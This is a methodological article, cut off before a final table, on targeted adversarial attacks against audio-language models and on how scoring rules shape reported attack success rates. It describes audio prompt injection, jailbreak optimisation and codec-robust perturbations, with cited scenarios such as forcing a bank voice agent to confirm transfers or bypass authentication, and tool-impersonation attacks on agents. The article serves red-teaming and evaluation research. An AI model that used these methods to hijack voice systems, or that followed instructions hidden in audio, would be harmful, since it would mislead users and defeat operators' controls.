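# Targeted attacks on audio-language models: measuring success and comparing transcription with instruction-following systems

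## Transcription models, instruction-following models and targeted attacks

A targeted attack on an audio model is a change to a recording that makes the model produce words the attacker chose in advance. A listener may notice nothing, or only a faint hiss. Much of the early work dealt with transcription models, which write down the words spoken in a recording. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered ordinary speech and music so that one such model transcribed phrases they had chosen. More recent work focuses on audio-language models, which join an audio-processing front end to a large language model. Most of these models follow instructions, so a user can supply a recording, ask something about it, and get an answer in text or speech.

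Researchers usually report a success rate, the share of attack attempts that meet some stated criterion. The abbreviation ASR can mean "attack success rate" or "automatic speech recognition", and occasionally it means both in the same paper. How far a success rate measured on a transcription model applies to an instruction-following model depends on what each kind of model computes and what the attacker has to know about it.

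### One recording, three systems

For example, an attacker might have a ten-second recording of a man reading a ferry notice, which says that the boat leaves at half past six and passengers should be at the pier ten minutes early. The attacker wants the output to contain the words "the library closes at noon". The ferry recording is the carrier, and the library sentence is the target string. A harmless target string is enough because the test is whether the attacker can control the output at all. At 16,000 samples a second, the recording is a list of 160,000 numbers.

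A transcription model turns those numbers into the text of the ferry notice. DeepSpeech, the model that Carlini and Wagner attacked, splits the audio into 50 frames a second and computes, for each frame, a probability for every letter, the space and a "blank" symbol. A decoding step then merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks, so that "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". Each frame adds at most one character, so ten seconds of audio can yield at most 500 characters.

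*There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) describes how Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, works. An encoder converts the sound into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder produces text from them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on both the sound and the tokens before it. A few starting tokens set the language and the task. Whisper's decoder is therefore a modest language model, and an attack on Whisper resembles an attack on a chatbot more than an attack on DeepSpeech does.

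In a pipeline, an ordinary language model receives the transcription model's text along with a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service) and the user's request. If the user asks when the ferry leaves, but an attack has changed the transcript to "the library closes at noon", the language model will probably reply that the recording does not mention a ferry. An attack can therefore produce the transcript the attacker wanted without determining the final answer. The pipeline also produces a transcript that the operator can log and inspect.

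An end-to-end audio-language model takes in the sound with the system prompt and the request, and produces an answer, such as "At half past six", without first making a transcript. A successful attack makes the model answer the ferry question with the library sentence. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shift from pipelines towards this design to the acoustic detail that a transcript loses and the delay that each extra stage adds. Pipelines are still available, however. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* offers a single voice model and a chained pipeline as alternatives, and its *Realtime and audio* lists a separate transcription session for customers who want text without a model-generated response. Anyone testing a "voice assistant" should first find out which of these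 systems it is.

### How sound gets into a language model

The survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the typical audio-language model into an audio encoder, an adapter and a language model. The encoder does the same job as Whisper's encoder, which is often the one used. The adapter shortens the encoder's output and maps it into the space of vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model then acts as the decoder, generating the answer token by token.

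An instruction-following model can be built on the encoder of a transcription model. According to Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Qwen2-Audio, a frequent target in this literature, takes the encoder of Whisper large-v3, halves the length of its output by pooling, and feeds the result to a seven-billion-parameter language model. *FireRedAudio* (2026) describes a newer model whose encoder also starts from Whisper large-v3. This encoder produces 50 vectors a second, which the adapter reduces to 12.5, so the ferry notice reaches the language model as about 125 vectors. However, Wang and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen2-Audio retrained the whole encoder on a wide range of audio tasks, so a perturbation that works on Whisper may not work on Qwen2-Audio.

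These models take continuous input, meaning that the vectors can have any values and a small change in the sound produces a small change in what the language model receives. For discrete input, a tokenizer also compares each vector with a fixed list, the codebook, and replaces the vector with the number of the nearest entry. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), for example, a Whisper encoder extracts features, the tokenizer shortens the sequence by a factor of four, and eight successive quantizers convert it to audio tokens, with each quantizer encoding what the previous ones left over. The language model can then treat audio tokens much as it treats words. In the discrete model of *Beyond Transcription* (2026), audio tokens are extra entries in the vocabulary, and the developers could skip the training stage that aligns an adapter. Hybrid designs use both kinds of input, as in *Kimi-Audio Technical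 Report* (2025), where the model adds continuous Whisper features to the embeddings of discrete tokens before the language model processes them.

Developers choose between continuous and discrete audio input for reasons unrelated to security. Continuous input keeps more acoustic detail, while discrete tokens suit a language model that also has to generate speech. The choice affects attackers because most targeted attacks rely on gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each audio sample. Discrete models pick the nearest codebook entry, and a tiny change usually leaves the same entry nearest, so the output stays the same and the attacker has no usable gradient. Chen and colleagues worked around this with a smooth approximation of the selection step. A low success rate on a discrete model may therefore reflect a poor approximation as much as a robust model,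 and the failure of a method built for continuous input is not evidence that the model is safe. Of the 13 models in Chen and colleagues' study, nine use continuous input, three use discrete input and one is a hybrid.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The general form of a targeted attack fits on one line:

$$\min_{d}\; L\big(f(x+d),\,y^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|\le\epsilon$$

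The carrier $x$ is the 160,000 samples of the ferry recording. The perturbation $d$ is a list of numbers of the same length, which the attacker adds to $x$. The model $f$ assigns probabilities $f(x+d)$ to possible outputs when it processes the altered recording. The target string $y^*$ is "the library closes at noon". The loss $L$ measures how improbable the target is under those probabilities. For models that generate tokens, it is the cross-entropy, the sum (or average) of the negative logarithms of the target tokens' probabilities. The double bars denote the size of $d$, often measured as the largest change to any single sample, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that size. The attacker computes how $L$ changes with each sample, adjusts $d$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, trims it back inside the limit, and repeats.

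A low loss makes the target likely but doesn't guarantee it. If the library sentence has five tokens and the altered recording gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.59. If one of the five has a probability of 0.01 instead, the sentence's probability is below 0.007. Olivier and Raj ran into this problem with Whisper, where the first token was especially hard to change, so they gave it extra weight in the loss. The tester can only confirm that the target has appeared by running the model and reading its output.

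For DeepSpeech the loss has to add up every frame-by-frame spelling that reduces to the target. For a model that generates tokens it is simpler to write but depends on more. With $s$ for the system prompt and $u$ for the user's request, the loss for an instruction-following model is

$$L=-\sum_{i}\log p\big(y^*_i \mid y^*_{<i},\,s,\,u,\,x+d\big)$$

where $y^*_i$ is the $i$-th token of the target and $y^*_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. The symbols $s$ and $u$ are there because the model computes each token's probability from everything in its input. After "When does the ferry leave?" a time of day is a likely answer, and "the library closes at noon" is at least the right sort of sentence. After "Is the speaker a man or a woman? Answer in French" almost every token of the target is improbable, and the same $d$ may fall short. In Whisper the only counterpart to $s$ and $u$ is the handful of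 starting tokens, which an attacker can usually guess.

An attacker who does not know the request can minimise the average loss over a sample of plausible ones. Chen and colleagues did this with 100 requests for each target and tested on 100 others. The system prompt can also conflict directly with the target. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) tried to force a favourable verdict from a model whose system prompt made it a job interviewer. They attributed part of the difficulty to competition between that prompt and the injected verdict. A success rate for an instruction-following model is hard to interpret without the prompts used.

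Some attacks don't add $d$ directly to $x$, as the "$x+d$" in the formula implies. Roh and colleagues use a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a compact code and decodes it again. They alter the code, so their $\epsilon$ limits the change to the code and doesn't directly measure loudness. Chen and colleagues filter the carrier so that the change resembles the echo of a room. Both attacks still use the loss on $y^*$ to guide the search.

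### What counts as a targeted attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, even if it is gibberish. The attacker raises the loss on the correct transcript, whereas a targeted attacker lowers the loss on a chosen string. Olivier and Raj call untargeted attacks much easier. Carlini and Wagner thought them mostly uninteresting for speech, since a misspelt word in a transcript does little for an attacker. The goal is even less well defined for an instruction-following model, because a question can have many correct answers, with no single one whose loss the attacker should raise.

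Jailbreaks are targeted in a looser sense than attacks that force a model to output a string as the attacker wrote it. A jailbreak gets a model to give harmful content that it would normally refuse, in any wording. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses an evaluator to label each response safe or unsafe under a written policy, and defines the success rate as the share labelled unsafe.

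Roh and colleagues describe forcing a model to output an exact string as "strictly harder" than a jailbreak, because the attacker must control every token. That seems too strong. A jailbreak has many acceptable outputs, but safety training works against all of them, while developers don't train models to refuse harmless strings such as a library's closing time. Which is harder depends on the string and the model. The two kinds of attack also overlap, since several of the jailbreaks that Chen and colleagues review optimise the audio so that the model begins with an affirmative reply to a harmful request. The attacker forces those words to get a harmful answer, so a test that checked only for them would not show whether anything harmful followed.

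A per-recording perturbation is computed for one carrier. The $d$ that turns the ferry notice into the library sentence will most likely fail on a recording of a train announcement, so the attacker would have to compute a new one. A universal perturbation is one signal meant to work on many recordings, and the attacker finds it by minimising the average loss over a training set of them. Ma and colleagues built theirs as a short clip that goes in front of any speech, so it needs no alignment with the words that follow. One of their aims was to silence the model by making it output its end-of-text token first, which amounts to a targeted attack with an empty target string.

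Chen and colleagues' audio is universal in another respect. It is made for one carrier recording but should work whatever the user asks, so they call it "context-agnostic". A paper that claims generality may mean that its attack works across recordings, requests or models, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

### Who the attacker is, and what the attacker can see

In most jailbreak studies the attacker is the user, who controls both the recording and the request and doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone. In one of Roh and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker calls a bank's voice agent and controls everything said on the line but not the bank's system prompt. The caller also needs to have the carrier audio ahead of time, because a perturbation made for a specific recording can't be computed fast enough for live speech. A third party who supplies a file has the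 least control. Someone else uploads the ferry notice, or plays it in an online meeting, and asks a question the attacker never sees. Chen and colleagues study this case, which is why their attack has to work with unknown requests and the altered recording has to sound ordinary to the person using it. In another of Roh and colleagues' scenarios, a musician uploads a track to a service that screens for AI-generated music. The musician is also supplying a file, but the request comes from the service and may be the same every time.

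Access is separate from position. Audio researchers mostly use "white-box" to mean that the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients through it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves the term for attackers with full knowledge, including the training data, and uses "gray-box" for those who have the parameters but not the training data. Many audio attacks labeled white-box would be gray-box by that definition. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs, sometimes with the model's confidence scores.

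An attacker may need more access to the model while preparing the audio than when using it. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to gradients during preparation and controls only the audio afterwards. This is realistic for a model whose parameters anyone can download. For a closed commercial model, the attacker would have to prepare the audio on a substitute and hope that it transfers. Chen and colleagues point out that some providers publish close relatives of their commercial models, which could serve as substitutes. Roh and colleagues contrast their own attack with one that assumes much more access, because it adds the perturbation directly to the encoder's internal vectors, which an attacker can't do by uploading a file.

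### How large a perturbation is

The usual measure of size is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. Olivier and Raj define it as

$$\mathrm{SNR}=20\,\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|d\|_2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. A higher figure means a quieter perturbation. At 40 dB the carrier has 100 times the amplitude of the perturbation, and at 20 dB ten times. Olivier and Raj worked mostly between 35 and 45 dB. In their main comparison Roh and colleagues worked at about 5.8 dB, where the perturbation has roughly half the amplitude of the carrier, although some of that difference may come from the codec, which does not return a recording exactly even when nobody has altered the code. Two success rates obtained so far apart on this scale describe very different attacks.

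The definitions vary too. Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the carrier and report a negative number, so their −31 dB is not an SNR of 31 dB. A perturbation consisting of a single loud click would score badly on their scale but very well on SNR. In the SNR formula, Chen and colleagues use the altered recording as the numerator, while Olivier and Raj use the carrier. The two formulas agree for a faint perturbation, but near 6 dB Chen and colleagues' formula gives a value about 1 dB higher if the perturbation is unrelated to the carrier. This discrepancy should vanish in Chen and colleagues' experiments because they rescale the altered recording to the carrier's loudness.

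Stated limits are worth checking against the reported figures. Olivier and Raj write that a targeted attack counts as successful only above 30 dB, but the successful attacks they report on the largest Whisper model average 26.6 dB, so they cannot have applied the rule there as written.

SNR is also a poor guide to what a person would notice. It averages over the whole recording, so it can miss that a hiss hidden by the ferry announcer's voice may be obvious in his pauses. It also counts an echo as noise, even if the echo sounds ordinary. SNR hardly applies to a clip placed before the speech, because the added sound and the carrier never overlap. The clip's length is a more useful measure in that case. In most of Ma and colleagues' experiments the clip lasted 3.2 seconds, which is long enough for any listener to hear.

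## Ways to score a targeted output

Once an attack has run and the model has answered, the tester needs a rule for deciding whether the answer counts as a success. If $o_i$ is the output of attempt $i$, and $s(o_i)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the success rate over $n$ attempts is

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(o_i)$$

Two papers can report very different success rates for equally effective attacks on the same model if they define $s$ differently or count different things in $n$.

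The library sentence is a poor target for showing this because it contains no digits and gives the model nothing to do. Suppose instead that the ferry recording goes to a phone assistant that can set alarms, and the user asks when the ferry leaves. The attacker wants the assistant to set an alarm for 6:45 and output "Alarm set for 6:45". That text, without a full stop, is the target string $T$.

### Comparing the output with the target string

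Whole-output exact match, the strictest rule, sets $s(o)=1$ only if $o$ matches $T$ character for character. It suits transcription models, whose output should contain only the transcript. *ADAGIO* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) presented a demonstration tool for attacks on DeepSpeech and counted an attack as successful only if the transcription contained no error. Without a defence, 92.45% of the attacks succeeded. None succeeded after the audio was compressed with MP3 or with AMR, a speech codec.

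False positives are very rare under exact match, but false negatives are common because a single wrong letter counts the same as a complete failure. For example, Das and colleagues report zero exact matches after MP3 compression, but the attacks still made the transcripts much worse. Word error rate against the true transcript was 0.40 for compressed recordings without an attack and 0.78 for those with one.

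A less strict version normalises both strings before comparing them, usually by lower-casing them and removing punctuation. If $g$ is the normalising function, $s(o)=1$ when $g(o)=g(T)$. DeepSpeech outputs little besides letters and spaces, so exact and normalised match give nearly the same result for Das and colleagues. Models that write ordinary prose end their sentences with full stops, and "Alarm set for 6:45." fails an exact match for that reason alone. But removing punctuation makes "4.50" and "450" the same string, which matters if the target is a sum of money, and normalising still doesn't match "a quarter to seven" with "6:45".

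To catch such variants, a tester can write a list $A$ of accepted aliases and set $s(o)=1$ if $g(o)$ matches any normalised entry. The attack on a model's internal encoder vectors that Roh and colleagues contrast with their own is scored with aliases. This method gives false negatives when an output uses a wording nobody thought of, and false positives when an entry, such as "OK", is so general that an ordinary answer matches it. The tester should finalise the list before reading any outputs, since later additions can raise the success rate but never lower it.

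An instruction-following model often outputs more than the target, so a scoring rule can require only that the output begin with $T$. Jailbreaks use a related device, the affirmative opening, but Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* that such an attack succeeds only if the model also continues properly. The scoring rule could likewise count an output that begins with $T$ but does not continue properly. It would also miss a reply that answers the ferry question first and confirms the alarm afterwards.

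Under the target-substring rule, $s(o)=1$ if $T$ appears word for word anywhere in $o$. Roh and colleagues use it, partly because a PIN with a wrong digit is useless to an attacker. The typical false positive is a reply that quotes the target while rejecting it. False negatives include every paraphrase and every change of format, such as "6.45" for "6:45".

The last of the string rules tolerates small errors. It counts a success when the word error rate, with the target as the reference text, is at or below a threshold $\theta$:

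$$\frac{S+D+I}{N}\le\theta$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the target. A low word error rate against the target means that the attacker got control of the output. Das and colleagues instead report word error rate against the true transcript, without a threshold, so a high value in their results means that the attack did damage.

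Word error rate gives every word equal weight, so getting a time wrong counts the same as getting "the" wrong. A fixed threshold is also stricter for shorter targets, since one wrong word gives an error rate of 0.25 for a four-word target but 0.05 for a twenty-word one. The target may also be close to the original transcript. Das and colleagues' usage example changes only the last word of a sentence, from "joanna" to "marissa". If that sentence had ten words, the unmodified recording would already have an error rate of 0.1 against the target and would count as a success under a lenient threshold.

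Some researchers compare meanings instead of words. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Kim, Dingeto and colleagues (2025) compute the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the output and the target, and require at least 0.8 as part of their condition for ending the search. This allows paraphrases, but it probably also allows "Alarm set for 6:15" when the target differs by one digit, since the embeddings of two such sentences tend to be very close.

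### Judging the behaviour

In a behaviour match, the tester writes a criterion $q$ instead of a target string, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the output meets it: $s(o)=J(q,o)$. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) scores many of its attacks on text agents this way. The agents are language models that call software tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The judge receives the criterion, the record of tool calls and the final reply, with instructions to give the tool calls priority. An agent that does what the attacker wanted counts as compromised even if it then reports an attack. In unclear cases, the judge must mark the attack as failed.

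A judge that reads only the text may accept "Alarm set for 6:45" from an assistant that has set no alarm, or miss an alarm that the assistant set without mentioning it. A fixed check on the tool calls avoids both errors, but it may count calls that failed. In an example from Birhan and colleagues, the check looked for calls to an impostor tool. The model made two, both returned a non-zero exit code, which normally means that a command failed, and the run ended with the text "Max turns reached". The check recorded a successful attack, which is right if the attacker only wanted the model to pick the wrong tool, but doubtful if the attacker wanted the calls to have an effect.

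### Six outputs under seven rules

The table scores six invented outputs for the alarm example. The alias list contains the target itself, plus "I'll wake you at 6:45" and "I'll wake you at a quarter to seven". The word-error threshold is 0.25, with case and punctuation normalised. An output counts as a behaviour match if the assistant sets an alarm for 6:45, or tells the user that it has done so or will. Only the last output includes a tool call, and the string rules apply only to its text.

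| Output | Exact | Normalised | Aliases | Begins with target | Target substring | Word error ≤ 0.25 | Behaviour match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone: "Alarm set for 6:45." | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inside a longer reply: "The ferry leaves at half past six. Alarm set for 6:45." | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Quoted in a refusal: "The recording contains the phrase 'Alarm set for 6:45', and I won't act on it." | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
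| One-digit error: "Alarm set for 6:15." | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Paraphrase: "I'll wake you at a quarter to seven." | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Tool call for 6:45, with the text "Done." | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Success rate | 0% | 17% | 33% | 17% | 50% | 33% | 67% |

The same six outputs give a success rate anywhere from 0% to 67%, depending on the scoring rule, and the 0% is due to a full stop. The rules also can't all be ranked from strict to lenient. Aliases and the word-error threshold both give 33%, but the target alone is the only output that passes both. The longer reply adds seven words to a four-word target, so its word error rate is 1.75, which is far over the threshold even though many people would call that rule lenient.

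Target substring and behaviour match disagree on three of the six outputs: the refusal, the paraphrase and the tool call. Their rates differ by less than three outputs because the errors partly offset each other. The behaviour match rate also depends on what the judge can see and on the criterion. Without the tool record, the judge sees only "Done." for the last output, and the rate falls to 50%. If the criterion requires that an alarm exist, only the last output passes and the rate is 17%.

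### Fixed rules and a model judge on real runs

How much the scoring rules diverge depends on which kinds of output a model produces. Birhan and colleagues provide some evidence, though from text agents rather than audio models. They ran six attacks on four models and scored the results both with fixed checks on the execution record and with a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, as judge. The average success rate was 76.7% with the fixed checks and 83.3% with the judge, and the judge's figure was higher for every model.

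The judge's higher overall success rate comes from a single attack, in which a malicious tool has a name much like that of a legitimate one, so it doesn't show that judges are generally more lenient. Each model was tested in 30 trials under each method, and the gap of 6.7 points amounts to 100 successes under the judge and 92 under the fixed check. For every model, this attack's success rate was 60% under the fixed check and 100% under the judge, which accounts for all eight extra successes. The fixed check recorded only whether the model had called the malicious tool, while the judge also considered whether the model trusted what the tool returned. Across the other five attacks, the judge's gains and losses cancel exactly. One of the losses was with GPT-5.5, whose rate when a whole server had the misleading name was 100% under the fixed check and 60% under the judge.

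The number of trials is also small. One trial moves a model's rate by 3.3 points, and each variant of an attack ran only once per condition. It is unclear from the description whether both methods scored the same runs or separate runs with matching settings. If the runs were separate, some of the difference is ordinary variation between runs. When Birhan and colleagues repeated another of their experiments four times, the standard deviation of a model's rate was as high as four points.

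Switching from one judge model to another can change the success rate more than switching from a fixed rule to a judge. For their main benchmark, Birhan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score 1,892 trials that Claude Haiku 4.5 had already scored, and the two agreed on 84.2%. For the small model Llama-3.2, however, the success rate was 74.1% with Haiku as judge and 50.5% with GPT-5.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku gave the lower rate, 34.0% compared with 41.0% from GPT-5.5. Reports of a behaviour-match rate should therefore name the judge and preferably include a sample of verdicts that people have checked.

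### Why a jailbreak score measures something else

A jailbreak score is a behaviour match whose criterion is that the reply is harmful. None of the six outputs in the table contains harmful text, so a harmfulness judge would presumably score them 0 out of 6, even though the attacker got the wanted result in several. Any harmful reply counts, whatever its wording, so a successful jailbreak may contain no words the attacker chose.

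StrongREJECT, a common scoring method for jailbreaks, makes the difference concrete. A judge model gives each reply a non-refusal score $r$, which is 0 or 1, and scores for specificity $a$ and convincingness $c$, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The total is

$$r\times\frac{a+c}{2}$$

and Kim and colleagues count a success at 0.25 or above. No target string appears in the formula. The threshold is also fairly low, since a reply that doesn't refuse passes with a quarter of the available marks for specificity and convincingness.

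Kim and colleagues describe an attack, WhisperInject, that has a target string. In the first stage, the researchers search for a harmful reply that the model itself will produce, using GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings as a guide. In the second, they use that reply as the target and alter a harmless recording ("Can you tell me a positive statement?") so that the model outputs it. The optimisation is targeted, but the headline rate measures harm, not how often the model reproduced the target text.

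That rate has changed between versions of the paper. The 2025 version claims success "exceeding 86%" on three models, the 3B and 7B sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. It used 23 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. The scores came from StrongREJECT with GPT-4o as judge, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and human raters. The February 2026 version covers five models and adds 100 requests from a second collection, JailbreakBench. It scores outputs with StrongREJECT, Llama Guard and a toolkit called JailbreakEval. Its abstract gives average success rates of 60–78%, but the averages in the main results table range from 46.4% to 80.9%.

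The models, the requests and one of the judges all changed, and any of these changes could account for the lower figures, so they are not evidence that the attack weakened or the models improved. Separating the effects would require comparing the original three models on the original 23 requests, under StrongREJECT, in both versions.

The 86% figure is not very reliable. It is the average of 87.0%, 85.5% and 85.5% for the three models, so two of the three fall short of the claim. Kim and colleagues also give the same three figures as the results of three runs with different random seeds, and they are unlikely to be both. With only 23 requests, each one changes the success rate by 4.3 percentage points. If an attack succeeds on 20 of them, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 68% to 95%, and repeated runs on the same requests do little to narrow it.

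The choice of judge also changed which model looked most vulnerable. Under StrongREJECT, the three models were almost level. Llama Guard gave 95.65% for the larger Qwen model and 73.91% for Phi-4, whereas human raters gave 73.91% and 78.26%, respectively. The human figure was below the StrongREJECT figure for all three models. One possible reason is that the search ended when GPT-4o gave an output a high enough score, and GPT-4o also did the final scoring, so the selected outputs would tend to score well again.

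Kim and colleagues also tested how much the choice of target matters. When they replaced the harmful replies drawn from the model with ones from AdvBench, the success rate on the smaller Qwen model fell from 87.0% to 42.03%, while on Phi-4 it rose slightly, from 85.5% to 88.40%. On some models at least, an attacker who needs a specific string has a much harder task than one who can use whichever harmful text is easiest to get from the model. A test of targeted output has to require a specific string, so the 86% does not reliably predict the success rate in such a test.

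Their test for whether a listener would notice the attack has a similar problem. Participants had to say whether the altered recording sounded like "Can you tell me a positive statement?" People can answer yes even if they hear a lot of noise, because the question is about the words. At the smallest perturbation limit tested, the signal-to-noise ratio was 7.08 dB, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the change is imperceptible. They also report that the largest change to any sample was 0.417, although the stated limit was 0.01.

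Chen, Song and colleagues report success rates that are even harder to compare with one another, because the attackers have different tasks. An attacker who controls the whole spoken prompt succeeds at least 46% of the time on every model tested. This attacker asks for something harmful and has to overcome a refusal. An attacker who can only play a sound after somebody else has finished speaking succeeds nearly 100% of the time. In this case the user has asked for something innocent, such as comfort, and the attacker may want only an unhelpful or misleading reply, which the model has probably had less training to avoid.

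It is also odd that perturbations meant to work on many prompts succeed at least 87% of the time for the attacker with full control, since they should be harder to find than perturbations for a single prompt. The minimums for the two kinds of perturbation probably cover different sets of models. In an earlier test, Chen, Song and colleagues converted known text jailbreaks to speech and used a classifier built on Llama 2 to decide what counted as a jailbreak. Those attacks succeeded in only 9.1% of attempts on average against end-to-end models.

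### Attempts, sampling and the denominator

Even with $s$ settled, the rate depends on how many tries each target gets. If one try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try independently reaches the target with probability $p=0.05$, the chance that at least one of $k=20$ tries reaches it is 64%. An attack that fails 19 times out of 20 can therefore have a reported success rate of 64% if a target counts as reached when any of 20 tries succeeds.

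*ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeated attempts can raise the success rate. Its system searches for a harmless-looking written question and an audio clip that together produce a harmful answer. A language model writes the question and a description of the clip, then revises them after reading the target model's response and a judge's comments. This jailbreak test has no target string and no fine-grained perturbation, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success in the same way. With no revisions, the success rate was between 23% and 30%. With up to 30 revisions, it was 88% on Audio Flamingo 3, 74% on Qwen2-Audio and 68% on MiMo-Audio. Most of the gain came in the first ten rounds.

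Simply regenerating the sound also raised the success rate. For attacks that use environmental sounds, He and colleagues made several versions of a clip from one description and kept the first that got an unsafe response. On MiMo-Audio, the success rate was 49% with one version and 85% with sixteen. If every version had an independent 49% chance of success, sixteen would almost always be enough, so some objectives must have been much harder than others, and generating more versions does little for those.

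A reader therefore can't use the formula to convert a published best-of-$k$ rate into a single-try rate. Suppose a tester has ten altered recordings. If each works half the time, the single-try rate is 50% and the best-of-four rate is 94%. If five always work and five never do, both rates are 50%. A reader needs the results for each recording to tell the two cases apart.

When a model samples its output at random, the same recording can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Most language models choose each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. The attacker usually can't control this setting. A study by He and colleagues replayed fixed attacks at different temperatures, and success on Audio Flamingo 3 fell from 86% at 0.3 to the low to mid 70s between 0.7 and 1.2. On MiMo-Audio it was down to 10% at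 1.5. The effect could well be stronger for an exact target string, because a single unlikely token is enough to break the string, while an answer can be reworded in many ways and still be harmful. A tester should use the deployed system's settings if they are available, run each recording several times and report the average.

Selection adds to the problem because the best attempt kept from a search may owe some of its success to luck. He and colleagues guard against one form of this by using separate judges. MD-Judge guides the search, and Llama Guard 3 scores the retained attempt once, without feeding the score back into the search. In WhisperInject, GPT-4o does both jobs. But Llama Guard 3 scores the response stored during the search rather than a new one, so the result shows that the attack worked at least once, not how reliably it would work again.

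The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. He and colleagues divide by all 520 objectives in AdvBench and count an objective as a failure if the written question is unsafe. On Audio Flamingo 3, this gives a success rate of 31.2% for AJailBench, a set of ready-made audio jailbreaks, and 12.6% for JALMBench, another such set. However, only 68.6% of AJailBench's questions and 25.3% of JALMBench's pass the check on the written text. Dividing by the questions that pass gives about 45% for AJailBench and 50% for JALMBench. The larger denominator shows how often the whole procedure works, while the smaller one shows how the model responds to inputs that get past the filter.

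Attacks with several stages also require a choice about which failures to count. In the 2025 version of WhisperInject, the first stage found a usable target for 91.3% of the requests, and the full attack succeeded on 86.0% of all requests. Excluding the requests without a usable target would raise the success rate to 94%. The same choice applies to technical failures. In the main benchmark of Birhan and colleagues, 25 of the 3,375 trials ended in a provider error before the agent had done anything, and they counted these as failed attacks. Excluding them would have raised the average success rate of 64.4% by only about half a point, but excluding errors would matter in a test with 23 items.

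A published success rate sometimes doesn't match the number of attacks described. Das and colleagues describe 500 attacks, five for each of 100 recordings, and report that 92.45% succeeded. No whole number of successes out of 500 gives that rate, since 462 would be 92.4% and 463 would be 92.6%. Either they left some attacks out of the count or the figure is some other kind of average. Reporting the number of successes and the number of attacks with the percentage would have shown which.

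## What a target-substring success rate shows

In the abstract of *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh and colleagues report that their attack, CodecAttack, reached an average target-substring success rate of 85.5% on audio compressed with Opus, a codec common in messaging apps and internet calls. Their appendix breaks the results down by model, scenario, codec and perturbation size, so readers can check which results make up the average and what conclusions it supports.

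### How CodecAttack survives compression

A lossy codec saves space by discarding the parts of a sound that listeners are least likely to miss. A perturbation added directly to the waveform is often partly in those parts, so compression can destroy it. Roh and colleagues put their perturbation in the part that a codec keeps. They add a limited change to the carrier's code in EnCodec, a neural codec, and decode the result into an ordinary audio file. The victim's system doesn't need to use EnCodec, because it receives the file after another codec has compressed it.

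The objective is a variant of the general one for targeted attacks:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{b}\,L\big(f(C_b(D(z+\delta))),\,y^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $z$ is the carrier's code, $\delta$ is the change to it, and $D$ is the decoder. $C_b$ compresses and decompresses the sound with Opus at bitrate $b$, and $\mathbb{E}_b$ is an average over several bitrates. Opus has no usable gradient, so the researchers run the real codec to compute the model's output but treat the sound as unchanged by it when they compute the gradient. They also include some steps without compression.

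Training on compressed audio matters most at low bitrates. When Roh and colleagues left it out, the success rate on uncompressed music was 100%, slightly above the full method's 97.5%. At 32 kbps and below, the success rate fell to zero, while the full method reached up to 60%.

They attribute the attack's robustness to the frequencies its energy occupies. About 88% of the perturbation's energy is below 4 kHz, where codecs spend most of their bits, compared with 70% for a perturbation made directly in the waveform. Random changes to the code also put about 92% of their energy below 4 kHz, so the concentration comes mainly from EnCodec's decoder rather than the optimisation.

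### The tests and the scoring rule

In the first of three scenarios, a caller asks a bank's voice agent a routine question, and the target is a sentence such as a transfer confirmation or a reply that bypasses authentication. In the second, an AI interviewer assesses a job candidate, and the target is the verdict "Strongly Recommend Advancing". The third has two music tasks. The target in one is for a system that screens for AI-generated tracks to label the track human-produced, and in the other it is for a copyright checker to report no match.

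Roh and colleagues attacked three open models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. They count an attack as successful if the target string appears in the output after lower-casing, removing punctuation and collapsing spaces. They rejected a word-error threshold because it treats near misses unevenly across types of attack and inflates the success rate. They also argue that a system that calls tools would need the verbatim string to carry out the injected action.

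The table gives their success rates in percent at 128 kbps and the middle of the three perturbation limits tested. The first figure in each pair is for Opus, the codec used in training, and the second is for AAC-LC, a common music and video format not used in training.

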